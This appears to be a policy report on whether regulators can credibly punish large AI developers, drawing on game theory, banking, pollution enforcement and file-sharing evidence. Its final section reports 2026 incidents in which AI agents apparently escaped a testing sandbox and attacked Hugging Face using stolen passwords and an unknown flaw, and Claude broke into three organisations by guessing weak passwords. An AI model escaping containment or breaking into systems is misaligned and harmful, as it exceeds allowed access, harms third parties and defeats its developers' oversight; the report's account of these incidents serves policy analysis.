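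Leaving part of the outcome to chance can make a threat easier to believe. The Nobel Prize's *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) explains that Schelling recommended such threats between nuclear powers, because a threat is more credible when the side making it expects to lose less by retaliating. Suppose a regulator must refer serious cases to a court, which orders the punishment half the time. The regulator then expects to lose 2.5 instead of 5 by referring a case. If the referral alone earns it the 3 in future compliance, it will refer the case. A half chance of a €600 million fine still deters the developer in the example. But this works only if the regulator gives up control of the decision, since a regulator that could withdraw the case before judgment would face the original choice again.

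### Few developers, each hard to replace

Having only a few large developers helps a regulator find violations, but it also raises C, because customers and the government itself may depend on each company. A developer can deliberately increase this dependence. Schelling noted that the best defence against a threat is to carry out the act it would deter before anyone makes the threat. Just as people build on a flood plain because they expect levees, a company could persuade hospitals, banks and ministries to adopt its model before the regulator acts, which would make a suspension order much more harmful.

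Suppose that a regulator would lose 30 units by suspending every large developer, and that its loss from suspending one is proportional to that developer's market share. Suppose also that each suspension gains it future compliance worth 3 units. With ten equal developers, the loss from each suspension is 3, which only just equals the gain. With three equal developers, the loss is 10. If one company has half the market and another has 2%, the losses are 15 and 0.6, so the regulator can credibly threaten only the smaller one.

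This is a problem for the announced order of punishment discussed earlier, in which each company complies because it expects those ahead of it to comply. If the largest developer is first in line and everyone expects the regulator to spare it, the announcement will have little effect. The regulator could instead begin with the company it would find easiest to punish. Chassang and colleagues assume that audits cost the government nothing up to a fixed number, but they suggest that this limited capacity can also represent a limited ability to commit to expensive audits after the fact. Hiring more staff might therefore not help a regulator that is unwilling to use them.

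Banking has a long literature on the same problem. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* lists bank safety supervision among the areas where Kydland and Prescott's idea matters most. In *Too Big to Fail* (2004), Gary Stern and Ron Feldman argued that lenders to the largest banks expect a government rescue and therefore do too little to restrain the banks' risk-taking. They thought a promise never to rescue a bank would not change this as long as a failure could damage the whole financial system. They wanted governments to reduce that potential damage in advance, so that officials would be willing to let a bank fail.

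In a 2006 review of the book, Frederic Mishkin thought that Stern and Feldman had overstated the problem and given too little credit to a 1991 law that tightened bank supervision. The financial crisis soon gave their warning more weight. In September 2008 the US government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail, then rescued the insurer AIG the next day. Carrying out a threat builds a reputation only if the government can bear to do it again, and the consequences of Lehman's failure made another failure look too harmful to allow.

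Suspending an AI model might do less harm than letting a bank fail, because the model's customers might move to a competitor within days, while a bank's failure can start a panic at other banks. But officials may find it even more tempting to spare a developer than to rescue a bank, because a rescue costs public money immediately and sparing a developer costs nothing that appears in a budget.

Military use and international rivalry could raise the cost further. If the armed forces use a company's models, a suspension could disrupt their work, and a government that believes it is racing another country may regard any delay as a loss. A foreign regulator does not share these worries about another country's companies, but their home government may retaliate, as the United States has threatened to do over EU fines. (A later section covers this.)

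Brandon Garrett found a similar reluctance in US criminal law. *Too Big to Jail* (2014) examines deferred prosecution agreements, in which federal prosecutors eventually drop a charge against a large company if it pays and reforms. Garrett found that prosecutors charged no individual employee in about two-thirds of these agreements. Prosecutors feared causing another collapse like that of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that failed after its indictment in 2002. The Supreme Court later overturned the firm's conviction.

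That fear may be exaggerated. Gabriel Markoff looked for publicly traded companies that went out of business because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010 and found none. If AI regulators similarly overestimate C, they will back down unnecessarily, and developers have good reason to encourage the mistake. But Markoff could count only companies that were convicted, and prosecutors may have spared those most likely to collapse. A settlement can also sometimes be the better outcome, since a monitor inside a company may improve its conduct more than a conviction would. That depends on whether prosecutors check that the company carries out the promised reforms, and Garrett thought they often checked too little.

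The market-share example suggests that competition is a partial remedy. When several developers offer similar products, each is easier to replace and so easier to punish, and ten or fifteen developers are still few enough to watch. But this remedy fails if they all break the rules together. Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer described a similar problem in banking in 2007 as "too many to fail". A government that would let one bank fail has to rescue many banks that fail at once, so banks gain from taking the same risks. Similarly, a regulator could suspend one developer that skipped a test, but it could hardly suspend every developer if they all skipped it.

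A regulator can also choose punishments that spare customers. A fine leaves the model running. An order that stops the company from training its next model or taking on new customers hurts the company without cutting off existing customers. Threats of these penalties should be more believable than a threat of full suspension.

### Binding the regulator in advance

Governments can try to make punishment believable by making it less damaging for the regulator to punish, making it more damaging for the regulator to back down, or giving the decision to someone else. A legislature can take the decision away from the regulator by fixing the penalty in a statute. Schelling gives the example of American officials who negotiate under a law that Congress will not meet in time to change, so foreign governments know the officials cannot give way.

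Most AI laws set only a maximum fine, which does not commit anyone to imposing it. A minimum fine is a stronger commitment, but only after someone has found a violation. A regulator that wants to avoid a confrontation can decide that the company's conduct was not quite a violation, and the company's lawyers will argue for that reading. Schelling described how parties use ambiguous wording to release each other from commitments. Narrower rules that are easier to check leave less room for this kind of reinterpretation.

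A legislature can also change a fine that it has fixed in law. In another of Schelling's examples, a house buyer bets a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000. The seller should now have to accept $16,000, but could instead pay the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. Similarly, a company facing a fine fixed in law can negotiate with the legislature instead of the regulator. Fixing the fine in law works best when the legislature is slow to act or hard to persuade, but a large company that employs people in many electoral districts may persuade it easily.

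A threat is more believable when a pre-announced trigger sets off the penalty, because officials then have no discretion to back down when they are most tempted to. The 1991 law that Mishkin praised normally requires US regulators to close a bank within 90 days once its capital falls to 2% of its assets. An AI law could similarly order a developer to withdraw any model for which it had not filed a safety test within 14 days of release. Triggers work better for missing paperwork than for poor precautions, which are harder to check. They can also come too late. Many US banks that failed after 2008 left losses for the deposit insurance fund, partly because their reported capital did not fall until the damage was well advanced. Automatic penalties can also be imposed by mistake, and if officials can cancel mistaken penalties, companies will ask them to cancel correct ones.

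Some rules need less commitment because the regulator will still want to keep them later. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a regulator and a company that learn about a technology by expanding its use and by letting time pass. Expansion is irreversible. The company is at least as willing to gamble as society and may know more. The regulator caps the technology's level in each period and revises the cap as information arrives, which limits how fast the company can expand.

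Koh and Sanguanmoo call a policy "time-consistent" if the regulator would never want to replace it, whatever has happened so far. They identify three ways a policy can fail this test. A company may change its behaviour to influence the next version of the rule. The regulator may learn enough to rule out the situations that justified its original plan. Or the technology may advance so far that the regulator no longer gains from following through. Their adaptive cap avoids all three problems. When the technology has a finite number of levels, the cap is the only policy that avoids them and also gives the best guaranteed result, whatever the company knows or wants.

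The result concerns a different part of the problem from the game above. In the model, the penalty for exceeding the cap is infinite, and the regulator cares only about how the technology develops, so punishing a company does the regulator no harm. The regulator will therefore want to keep its rule, but a real regulator might still not dare to enforce it against a company the economy depends on. The model suggests that legislators should avoid caps fixed far in advance, since a regulator will come under justified pressure to abandon a cap that new evidence has made pointless.

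A government can let an independent agency with different incentives decide whether to punish. Kydland and Prescott showed that a government free to choose its policy each year can end up with higher inflation and no lower unemployment, because firms and workers expect it to allow inflation. The usual remedy is an independent central bank, whose head can be less willing to accept inflation than elected politicians are. Schelling similarly proposed handing a threat to an agent whose salary or reputation depends on carrying it out and who is not harmed by the other consequences. An AI agency of this kind would not be responsible for trade negotiations or defence contracts.

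Independence is worth little if a minister can cut the agency's budget or dismiss its head. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which also conducts trade policy and so has to deal with the diplomatic consequences of a fine. The Office's funding is also insecure. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission proposed 38 more staff for the Office's new enforcement tasks, but these posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. A well-protected agency could instead punish too much, because it does not bear the harm its decisions cause others. Courts would need to review its decisions, and each appeal gives the company more time.

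The threat of private lawsuits can be more believable than a regulator's threat, because victims do not care whether the company matters to the national economy and a government cannot easily stop them from suing. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving public-interest groups access to the regulator's information and the power to bring cases the regulator declines. This would be a considerable change in California, where only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. However, private parties may settle in secret, lack the technical evidence to win, or sue for money over trivial breaches. A legislature that wants to protect a company can also take away the right to sue.

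It is harder to persuade several enforcers to back down than one. Schelling pointed out that a buyer who bets that he won't pay above a certain price is more firmly committed if he bets with many people, because the seller would have to negotiate with all of them. If each of three regulators has a 60% chance of backing down and they decide independently, the chance that all three back down is about 22%. But a federal law that overrides state laws could remove many enforcers at once, and the same diplomatic pressure could work on all of them. Each might also wait for another to bear the cost of a case, since all of them benefit from the compliance that follows. A company facing several enforcers may also pay several times for one mistake.

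In Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid of sanctions, a regulator starts with persuasion, moves on to warnings and fines if the company resists, and revokes its licence only in the few cases where everything else has failed. If a punishment that puts a burden of 5 on the regulator can be split into five steps with a burden of 1 each, and each step protects 3 in future compliance, every step is believable even though the whole punishment was not. Schelling made a related point about brinkmanship, according to the Nobel Prize account. Threats to increase pressure in small steps are easier to believe, and the opponent can stop the increases at any point by giving way.

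Splitting the punishment works only if its cost is split too. If warnings cost little but the final suspension still costs 5, a developer that expects to survive the earlier steps will ignore all of them. It may also collect the whole gain from an early release while the regulator is still issuing warnings. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, who criticised the pyramid in 2008, added that a regulator facing a possible catastrophe may have to start near the top. For AI, this suggests escalating gradually over late reports and poor documentation, but immediately ordering a developer to stop if it is about to release something very dangerous.

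Published enforcement records make backing down embarrassing. Schelling thought that staking one's reputation could be the strongest commitment available, and sometimes the only one, but both the original demand and the final outcome have to be public. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private driver because it will face many similar claims. Shortly before the EU's enforcement powers began, a group of researchers and campaigners used this logic in a letter to the Commission. Soares reports that they said the credibility of the whole regime depended on using penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

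A public record can also make a regulator look weak. If it opens ten investigations and quietly closes them, its threats become less believable than if it had opened only two. Officials judged by the number of penalties they impose may pick easy cases against small companies. A vaguely worded settlement lets both sides claim victory, and other developers learn very little from it, so the regulator should publish what the company did, what it must now do and whether it has complied.

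None of these devices makes it easy to punish a large developer. Private suits and an independent agency probably do most to separate the decision to punish from the government's other interests, while statutory minimums and triggers work best for duties that are easy to check. A government determined to spare a company can undo any of these devices, but usually only slowly and in public.

### Leaving compliant companies alone

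A threat works only if compliance brings safety. If a regulator might fine a company that follows the rules, following them loses some of its value. Let p be the chance of a fine for a violator and r the chance for a company that complies. With a fine of s and a gain of g, complying costs r × s on average and violating yields g − p × s, so a threat deters when

(p − r) × s > g.

In the earlier example, a 0.4 chance of a €600 million fine gave an expected fine of €240 million, which deterred a developer that would gain €200 million by violating. Fining compliant developers weakens this threat. If a compliant developer faces a 0.1 chance of the same fine, violating raises its expected fine by only €180 million, so violating becomes profitable again.

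Kydland and Prescott's other example, patents, shows why such a promise is hard to believe. Once someone has invented a useful product, society would benefit if everyone could copy it freely. But an inventor who expected the government to allow this would not have bothered inventing it, so governments fix the length of a patent in advance. Similarly, an AI company might report a dangerous capability in its own model, and the regulator might then use the report to fine it. Or the company might spend heavily on testing, and the regulator might then raise the standard because the company has shown it can afford more.

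Chassang and colleagues' scheme includes the necessary promise that the government will never audit anyone who has settled. Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap similarly requires that a company be able to go right up to the limit without paying a penalty. A law could offer a safe harbour, which protects a company from penalties if it meets a published standard or reports its own mistakes. The protection should cover punishment for past conduct but leave the regulator free to order changes when it learns of a new danger, because developers would have good reason to doubt a promise never to intervene again.

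### Sanctions in models of an AI race

The game so far has involved one developer at a time, but competition is a large part of what makes skipping a safeguard profitable. Since *To regulate or not* (2019), The Anh Han and several co-authors have studied this competition using evolutionary game theory, in which companies copy the strategies that have earned others the most.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models sanctions in a race between two developers for a prize B, which lasts W rounds on average. A safe developer pays a cost in each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and moves at a speed s greater than 1, but if it wins or ties, there is a probability p_r that a disaster or setback makes it lose everything. The prize is much larger than anything the developers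 earn along the way.

Two safe developers each earn about B/2W per round. Two unsafe ones finish s times as fast but keep their earnings only with probability 1 − p_r, so they do better together by being safe if

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

An unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize, however. A developer that thinks its rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe will choose safety only if

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

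If skipping precautions makes a developer 50% faster, s is 1.5 and the two limits are 33% and 78%.

| Chance that unsafe development ends in disaster | What developers tend to do | What is best for them jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Skip precautions | Skip precautions |
| 33% to 78% | Skip precautions | Take precautions |
| Above 78% | Take precautions | Take precautions |

Regulation is useful only in the middle range, according to Han and colleagues. They add developers that play safe and punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to cooperate, which also slows the punisher somewhat. In the middle range, these sanctions reduced unsafe behaviour even when they slowed the punisher as much as the rival. Copying a rival's last move did not reduce it. The risk of being caught and losing that round's earnings also failed to deter unsafe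 developers, because those earnings are tiny compared with the prize. A fine could fail for the same reason if it leaves a company's lead intact.

When the risk of disaster was below 33%, effective sanctions made developers slower than was best for them, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Rewards that sped up safe developers avoided this problem. But they worked only if they helped the recipient more than they hurt the giver, and in the middle range sanctions usually did at least as well. Han and colleagues therefore suggest using rewards when nobody knows the risk and sanctions when it is clearly high.

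This advice depends on counting only the developers' losses. In the model, a disaster destroys only the unsafe developer's own gains, and the "collective" outcome is the developers' average earnings. If an accident could also injure the public, the range in which society wants precautions would begin well below 33%, and some of the apparent over-regulation would be justified.

The punishers in this model are rival companies, and their willingness to punish does not last. Once all developers act safely, those that would never punish earn as much as those that would, so non-punishers can spread. Unsafe developers then return, punishers drive them out, and the cycle starts again. A public regulator could similarly lose its readiness to punish after several quiet years, when its budget begins to look unnecessary.

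*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which two developers can agree beforehand to take precautions, provided both accept. A rival or an outside institution can then punish a developer that breaks the agreement, but not one that never made one. In a short race, this produced more safety in the middle range than punishment alone, without stopping risk-taking where it was favoured in the model. Developers that want an agreement skip precautions when their rival refuses one, so refusing does not give the rival an easy win over a careful competitor. In reality, this could be the worst outcome for everyone else, since one company's refusal would set off an unsafe race.

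Most of these models assume the regulator will carry out its threats. *Trust or Check?* (2026) finds that stronger institutional punishment favours safe development, but its regulator does not choose whether to punish. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) lets governments choose, along with AI companies and users. From each of 64 starting points, weak penalties and rewards led to a lasting failure to cooperate. With a suitable balance of stronger ones, governments regulated, companies produced accurate information and users relied on it. However, that model is about misinformation, and it has many governments that gradually copy more successful strategies, rather than a single regulator deciding whether to suspend a company that its own country's hospitals and army depend on.

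## What happened when other fields punished large firms and small actors?

Environmental agencies have inspected and fined factories for decades, and in the 2000s the music industry tried to deter millions of people from sharing songs online. Researchers found that factories generally polluted less after an inspection or a fine, even when the fine was for a neighbouring factory. File-sharers often cut back when a threat was new, but in Sweden, where the evidence on timing is clearest, most of the effect had disappeared after six months.

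### Large firms

The widest review of the evidence on companies is inconclusive. In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) found 265 studies of whether laws, inspections and punishments reduce crimes committed on a company's behalf. They grouped results by type of measure, by whether a study looked at individuals, companies or areas, and by whether it followed them over time. Of the 25 group averages, 16 pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant. Most analyses drew on fewer than ten studies.

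Across ten studies of punishing companies, the average correlation between punishment and lower offending was 0.08, with a margin of error that included zero. Even if the correlation is real, punishment would account for less than 1% of the variation in offending. Combined measures, such as inspections together with fines, had a slightly higher average correlation of 0.11 across six company-level studies, which was statistically significant. These figures may be too high, because Simpson and colleagues found that studies with weaker designs tended to report stronger deterrence.

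Their results on inspections and other regulatory policies conflict. Eight studies that compared groups of companies found a large benefit, while 18 that used correlations found slightly more offending where regulation was stronger, though this could be due to chance. Simpson and colleagues speculate that too much regulation might provoke defiance. A simpler explanation is that regulators inspect companies they already suspect, so heavily inspected companies have more violations to begin with. *What works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and Rorie, 2016), a follow-up covering 58 studies, found that regulatory policy was the only type of measure with a significant effect when used alone, while laws and punishments had no significant effect.

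In *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, Gray and Shimshack (2011) looked at pollution control, mainly in the United States. They found that inspections and penalties substantially reduced later violations, both at the plants that regulators targeted and at other plants. Pollution also fell. According to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* (2012), some plants already complying with the law cut their emissions further after regulators fined another plant.

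The two reviews probably differ because pollution is easier to study than most corporate crime. Many factories regularly report their discharges, so researchers can compare a plant's pollution before and after an inspection. This reduces the bias that arises when regulators choose to inspect the worst plants. *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack, 2007), a paper for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes the main studies.

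| Sample | What regulators did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 77 pulp and paper mills, 1982–85 | Inspected a mill | Up to 20% less of one major water pollutant in the next quarter |
| 116 pulp and paper mills, 1979–90 | Inspected a mill or took action against it | Compliance with air pollution rules rose by about 10% |
| 8,411 hazardous-waste facilities | Raised potential fines 10- to 20-fold | Violations became about 15% less likely |
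| 217 pulp and paper mills | Imposed one more fine in a state | The state's violation rate fell by about two-thirds the next year |
| 249 power plants, 1996–2000 | Threatened or brought lawsuits | The threat cut emissions, and the lawsuits added little |

Shimshack and Ward's 2005 study of 217 mills gives the best evidence that punishing one company deters others. A fine affected every other mill in the state almost as much as the mill that paid it. Larger fines deterred more, while warnings without a fine had little effect. The effect of fines faded quickly, however, from a 67% reduction in the first year to 27% in the second. The study may also overstate the effect somewhat, since a state that imposes more fines may also be getting tougher in other ways.

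Research on street crime suggests that certainty deters more than severity, but the evidence on companies is less clear. In *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment*, environmental managers given hypothetical choices were as sensitive to the size of a fine as to its likelihood. But a 10- to 20-fold rise in potential fines for hazardous waste made violations only 15% less likely. Regulators may have raised the fines they imposed by much less than the law allowed.

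Company size also mattered in the study of 116 mills. Mills with large parent companies responded less to inspections than those with small parents, but more to enforcement actions. Another study that Shimshack describes found that chemical plants owned as subsidiaries released more toxic substances than other plants. This fits the earlier argument that a parent company can limit its potential losses by putting a risky activity into a subsidiary.

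Fines are only a small part of what environmental enforcement costs companies. The Regulatory Review reports that EPA enforcement in 2011 led to $168 million in fines and required companies to invest about $19 billion in pollution control. Some of the deterrence that researchers attribute to fines may therefore come from these required investments.

Inspections can become less effective over time. Shimshack cites a study of workplace safety in which inspections reduced injuries by about 19% in 1979–85, 11% in 1987–91 and 1% in 1992–98. Inspections that led to penalties reduced injuries more than those that did not.

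### What companies knew about other companies' punishments

Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, found little support for the idea that managers hear about fines on neighbouring plants and decide that breaking the law has become riskier. That is presumably how a fine on one plant would change what its neighbours do. The researchers chose eight serious cases that the EPA had publicised in 2000, with penalties that included a $9 million fine and a 41-month prison sentence. They telephoned the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 facilities, each in the same industry and area as one of the cases.

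Although 89% of respondents could remember some company being fined, only 42% recognised the case from their own industry when the interviewer described it. They also knew little about how often or how severely regulators punished companies. The median respondent recalled eight fines anywhere in the country over the past year or two, while Louisiana alone had fined 31 companies in one year. Of those who guessed the fine in their industry's case, 68% guessed roughly a tenth of the true amount or less.

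Even so, 63% said that news of a punishment elsewhere had at some point led them to act. Most had reviewed their environmental programmes, and about a third had installed new equipment. Larger companies were more likely to have acted. But managers who saw a higher risk of detection and fines were no more likely to have acted, which is hard to explain if fear of punishment was the main reason.

Thornton and colleagues suggest that fines work mostly by reminding and reassuring managers who already intend to comply. When these managers hear about a fine, they check that their own company's procedures are working. They also see that competitors who cheat can get caught, so paying for compliance is not foolish. In support of this, 85% of respondents considered the penalty in their industry's case reasonable, and most of the rest thought it too lenient.

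The survey has several weaknesses. Managers reported their own behaviour and may have misremembered it. They reported whether they had ever acted, but rated the risk of a violation as it seemed when they were surveyed, so those who acted years earlier may have been more afraid back then. They also estimated the risk for an imaginary plant with a serious violation, not for their own. Thornton and colleagues add that the United States had enforced environmental law seriously for more than 25 years by then, and that hearing about punishments may matter more when a law is new.

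### Small firms

About 70% of the facilities in that survey had fewer than 100 employees, so its finding about inattention to penalties is partly about small firms. Some small firms also know too little about the rules. Shimshack describes a survey of Danish livestock farmers in which those who knew the rules well had compliance levels 28% higher than those of farmers who knew them poorly. Farmers who want to comply may try harder to learn the rules, which would explain part of the difference. But a later study found that American facilities facing more complicated hazardous-waste rules broke them more often, which suggests that confusion does cause violations.

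Inspections seem to make small operators worry more about enforcement. In a survey of about 200 marinas and boatyards in Washington and California, operators inspected in the past five years were more worried about it than those who had not been. Past penalties for water pollution made no such difference. The survey did not measure pollution, so it cannot show whether the inspected operators polluted less.

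Many small businesses comply for reasons other than fear. Thornton and colleagues cite a survey of home builders who ranked their duty to follow building rules and their reputation for quality well above fear of fines. Fear and a sense of duty also don't always go together. In a survey of 421 marinas and boatyards, politically conservative operators were 13% more likely to be significantly concerned about regulatory action but 16% less likely to feel a duty to comply.

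A sense of duty and concern for reputation have limited effect on companies where competition is fierce and customers take little notice. *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, 2009) studied trucking, an industry with many small companies, and found that these motives did not reliably produce good environmental performance. A small AI company competing on price may be in a similar position.

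All these businesses have a fixed address or a registered vehicle that an inspector can visit. Many hobbyists who modify AI models have neither, so file-sharing is a closer comparison.

### Threatening millions of file-sharers

In September 2003 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents US record companies, sued 261 people for sharing music. By December 2008, when it announced that it would stop suing individuals on a large scale, it had taken legal action against about 35,000 people.

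Surveys by the Pew Internet & American Life Project suggest that the first lawsuits frightened people. The share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in spring 2003 to 14% at the end of the year, though some people may have kept downloading and stopped admitting it. By early 2005 the share had recovered to 22%, although legal shops such as iTunes accounted for part of the increase.

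Sudip Bhattacharjee and colleagues tracked what more than 2,000 file-sharers made available online, so they didn't have to rely on people's honesty. They reported in a 2006 paper that people who shared many songs, the industry's main targets, cut back more than those who shared few. But plenty of music was still available, because everyone else can copy a song if even a few people share it.

The risk to an ordinary downloader was tiny. Pew's 29% represented about 35 million people, so legal action against 35,000 people over five years reached about 0.1% of them. If a typical settlement was $4,000, the expected sanction was about $4 per downloader for the whole period. The first lawsuits probably worked as well as they did because people greatly overestimated this risk. Larger awards did not solve the problem, because few households could pay a sum like the $222,000 that a jury ordered Jammie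 Thomas to pay in 2007 for sharing 24 songs.

From 1 April 2009, a new Swedish law known as IPRED let copyright owners obtain the names of people they suspected of sharing files illegally. *Sweden’s Internet Traffic Drops by a Third*, a report on the website CircleID, says that peak traffic through the country's main exchange points fell from the usual 160 gigabits per second to about 110 that day. Traffic had been unusually high just before, which suggests that some people had downloaded extra files before the law took effect.

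*Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014) compared Sweden with Norway and Finland to separate the law's effect from wider trends. Over the first six months, the law reduced internet traffic by 16% and raised music sales by 36%. These effects then almost disappeared, and Adermon and Liang thought weak enforcement was the likely reason. Some internet providers had begun deleting the records that linked customers to their online activity, so copyright owners could not always find out whom to sue. An earlier version of the study, *Piracy, Music and Movies* (2010), found no significant effect on cinema ticket or DVD sales. Total internet traffic is a crude measure of piracy, but the Swedish result fits the earlier point about perceived risk. People reacted to the new law before anyone knew how strictly it would be enforced, and went back to sharing when little enforcement followed.

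Under a 2009 French law, an agency called HADOPI sent two warnings to people whose internet connections had been used for illegal file sharing, and could refer them to a court after a third offence. The court could fine them up to €1,500 and cut off their access for up to a month.

Researchers disagree about whether France's HADOPI law against online piracy worked. Brett Danaher and colleagues compared French iTunes sales with those in five other European countries and estimated in 2014 that the law had raised song sales by about 23% and album sales by about 25%. Much of the increase came before the enforcement agency had sent any warnings, as the public was learning about the law. Michael Arnold and colleagues surveyed French internet users and found no substantial deterrent effect. People who knew more about the law and the alternatives moved from the networks the agency monitored to other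 illegal sources. Sales may have risen at first even if the threat had little effect later, or iTunes may have grown faster in France for unrelated reasons.

Penalties were rare. French courts ordered only one disconnection, for 15 days, before the government abolished that punishment in 2013. Over about ten years, HADOPI cost roughly €82 million and its cases led to €87,000 in fines. The agency sent millions of warnings in those years, so many people were still sharing files. The low fines alone would not prove that the threat failed, since a threat that deters everyone produces no fines.

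### Action against central services

In January 2012 US authorities shut down Megaupload, a file-storage website that held large numbers of pirated films. They did this with one criminal case and did not have to identify or persuade any of the site's users.

Danaher and Michael Smith compared 12 countries where Megaupload's popularity had varied. They estimated that the shutdown raised two film studios' digital revenue by 6.5% to 8.5% over the next 18 weeks. The study did not cover other studios or later months. Other researchers found that the shutdown did little for cinema revenue, except for the biggest films.

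| Action | Target | Main estimate | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| US lawsuits, from 2003 | About 35,000 people | Downloaders fell from 29% to 14% of internet users | Partial recovery by early 2005 |
| Swedish law, 2009 | Anyone sharing illegally | Traffic down 16%, music sales up 36% | About six months |
| French warnings, from 2010 | Millions of people | iTunes sales up 23–25%, but no substantial deterrence in a survey | Disputed |
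| Megaupload shutdown, 2012 | One company | Digital film revenue up 6.5–8.5% | At least 18 weeks |

These figures measure different products in different countries, so they do not show that shutting a service works better than threatening its users. While it lasted, the Swedish law's effect on sales was larger than that of the Megaupload shutdown, but the shutdown had the advantage of not depending on users continuing to fear punishment.

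Users can still move to another service. When German authorities closed the film-streaming site kino.to in 2011, its users' piracy fell by about 30% for four weeks, but several smaller sites then took its place. In Britain, blocking the Pirate Bay alone in 2012 did not increase the use of legal services, while blocking many sites at once in later years did. (A later section considers similar action against companies that host AI models or supply computing power.)

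### What carries over to AI

A fine on one AI developer should influence the others, as a fine on one paper mill influenced other mills. All ten companies in the earlier examples would hear about a major fine on a rival, whereas most managers in Thornton and colleagues' survey did not recognise a serious case from their own industry. But a fine on a small developer might not worry the largest one, which could still expect the regulator to spare it.

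The rapid fading of the effect among paper mills is a bigger problem for an AI regulator. With only ten developers and few violations, several years could pass without a fine, and companies might start to doubt that the regulator would impose one. Inspections could help during those years, since they do not require a violation and had effects of their own on factories. They would be harder to do well at AI companies, because nobody has a test of whether a company has taken enough care that is as clear as measuring whether a mill's wastewater exceeds a numerical limit.

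Reminders may not help much with AI developers' most serious violations. News of a fine may prompt a manager who already wants to comply to check the company's paperwork or equipment, but a developer that skips a safeguard to gain €200 million does so deliberately. The size and likelihood of the sanction should matter more to that developer than they seemed to matter to the managers in the survey.

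The file-sharing cases suggest that a highly publicised threat could reduce hobbyists' illegal use of AI models, but only briefly if few prosecutions followed. A model, like a song, remains available as long as a few people keep sharing it. Some kinds of misuse may be easier to deter than copying music, which many people saw little wrong with. Someone caught making sexual images of a classmate, for example, risks disgrace as well as legal punishment.

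Most importantly, the regulators and record companies in these studies could recover from a failure and try again. The Swedish law helped record companies even though its effect lasted only about six months. But a single failure to deter the worst misuse of AI could be catastrophic.

Rare violations also make it hard to learn whether a law is working. Suppose ten developers each have a 5% chance of a serious violation every year, and a new law cuts that chance by two-thirds, as much as an extra fine reduced violations among paper mills. The chance of seeing no violations in the first five years would be 43% with the law and 8% without it, so a clean record would suggest that the law works but not prove it. Exactly one violation in five years would be even weaker evidence, with a chance of 37% under the law and 20% without it. The EPA's researchers had thousands of facilities to study and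 could keep studying them after a bad result.

An AI regulator could get more evidence by tracking smaller failures, such as missed deadlines for incident reports or safety tests. But a company may reliably file its reports, which takes little effort, and still skip a test that would delay its most important product. A good record on minor duties could therefore make the regulator too confident that companies are meeting the most important ones.

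## Have governments carried out their threats against large AI developers?

By early December 2026, no government had fined a developer over the year's most serious incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers. The European Commission had questioned both companies and was preparing formal proceedings, and California had sued OpenAI. The US federal government had opened an investigation, but its agreement with the companies was voluntary.

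| Date in 2026 | Step | What it forces a company to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August | The Commission gains the power to fine | Nothing until the Commission uses it |
| 29 August | First formal EU requests for information | Answer accurately |
| 29 September | White House accord with six companies | Nothing |
| 30 September | California subpoenas OpenAI | Hand over information |
| 6 November | More EU questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | Answer accurately |
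| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Nothing unless the state wins or OpenAI settles |
| December or January | Formal EU proceedings expected | Nothing until the Commission reaches a decision |

### The July break-ins

In July, OpenAI was testing two models in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models were GPT-5.6 and a more capable unreleased one, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. Agents running on these models got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen passwords and a previously unknown software flaw. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

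Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations during the company's security tests. KultureGeek reports that a testing partner, Irregular, had set up the tests wrongly, so Claude had real internet access in what should have been a simulation. Claude used simple methods, such as guessing weak passwords.

A threat of punishment would probably have affected the two companies differently. A company that believes its test is sealed off does not weigh a fine against the gain from breaking a rule, though the threat of a fine might make it check the set-up more carefully. California accuses OpenAI of something closer to knowingly taking a risk. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, and in the weeks before the attack ignored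 or missed signs that agents had already escaped. If that is true, a larger expected sanction could have changed the company's decision.

OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, so the July incidents were not isolated. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that this is the company's own count of lost control and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate attacks. Regulators would not have known about most of these cases without the company's help.

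### Four months of questions in Brussels

The attack on Hugging Face came about three weeks before the Commission could fine anyone. According to Soares, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, called the timing an "uncomfortable coincidence" and complained that Europe had stayed silent.

After a period of silence, the AI Office sent two sets of formal requests on 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks about complying.

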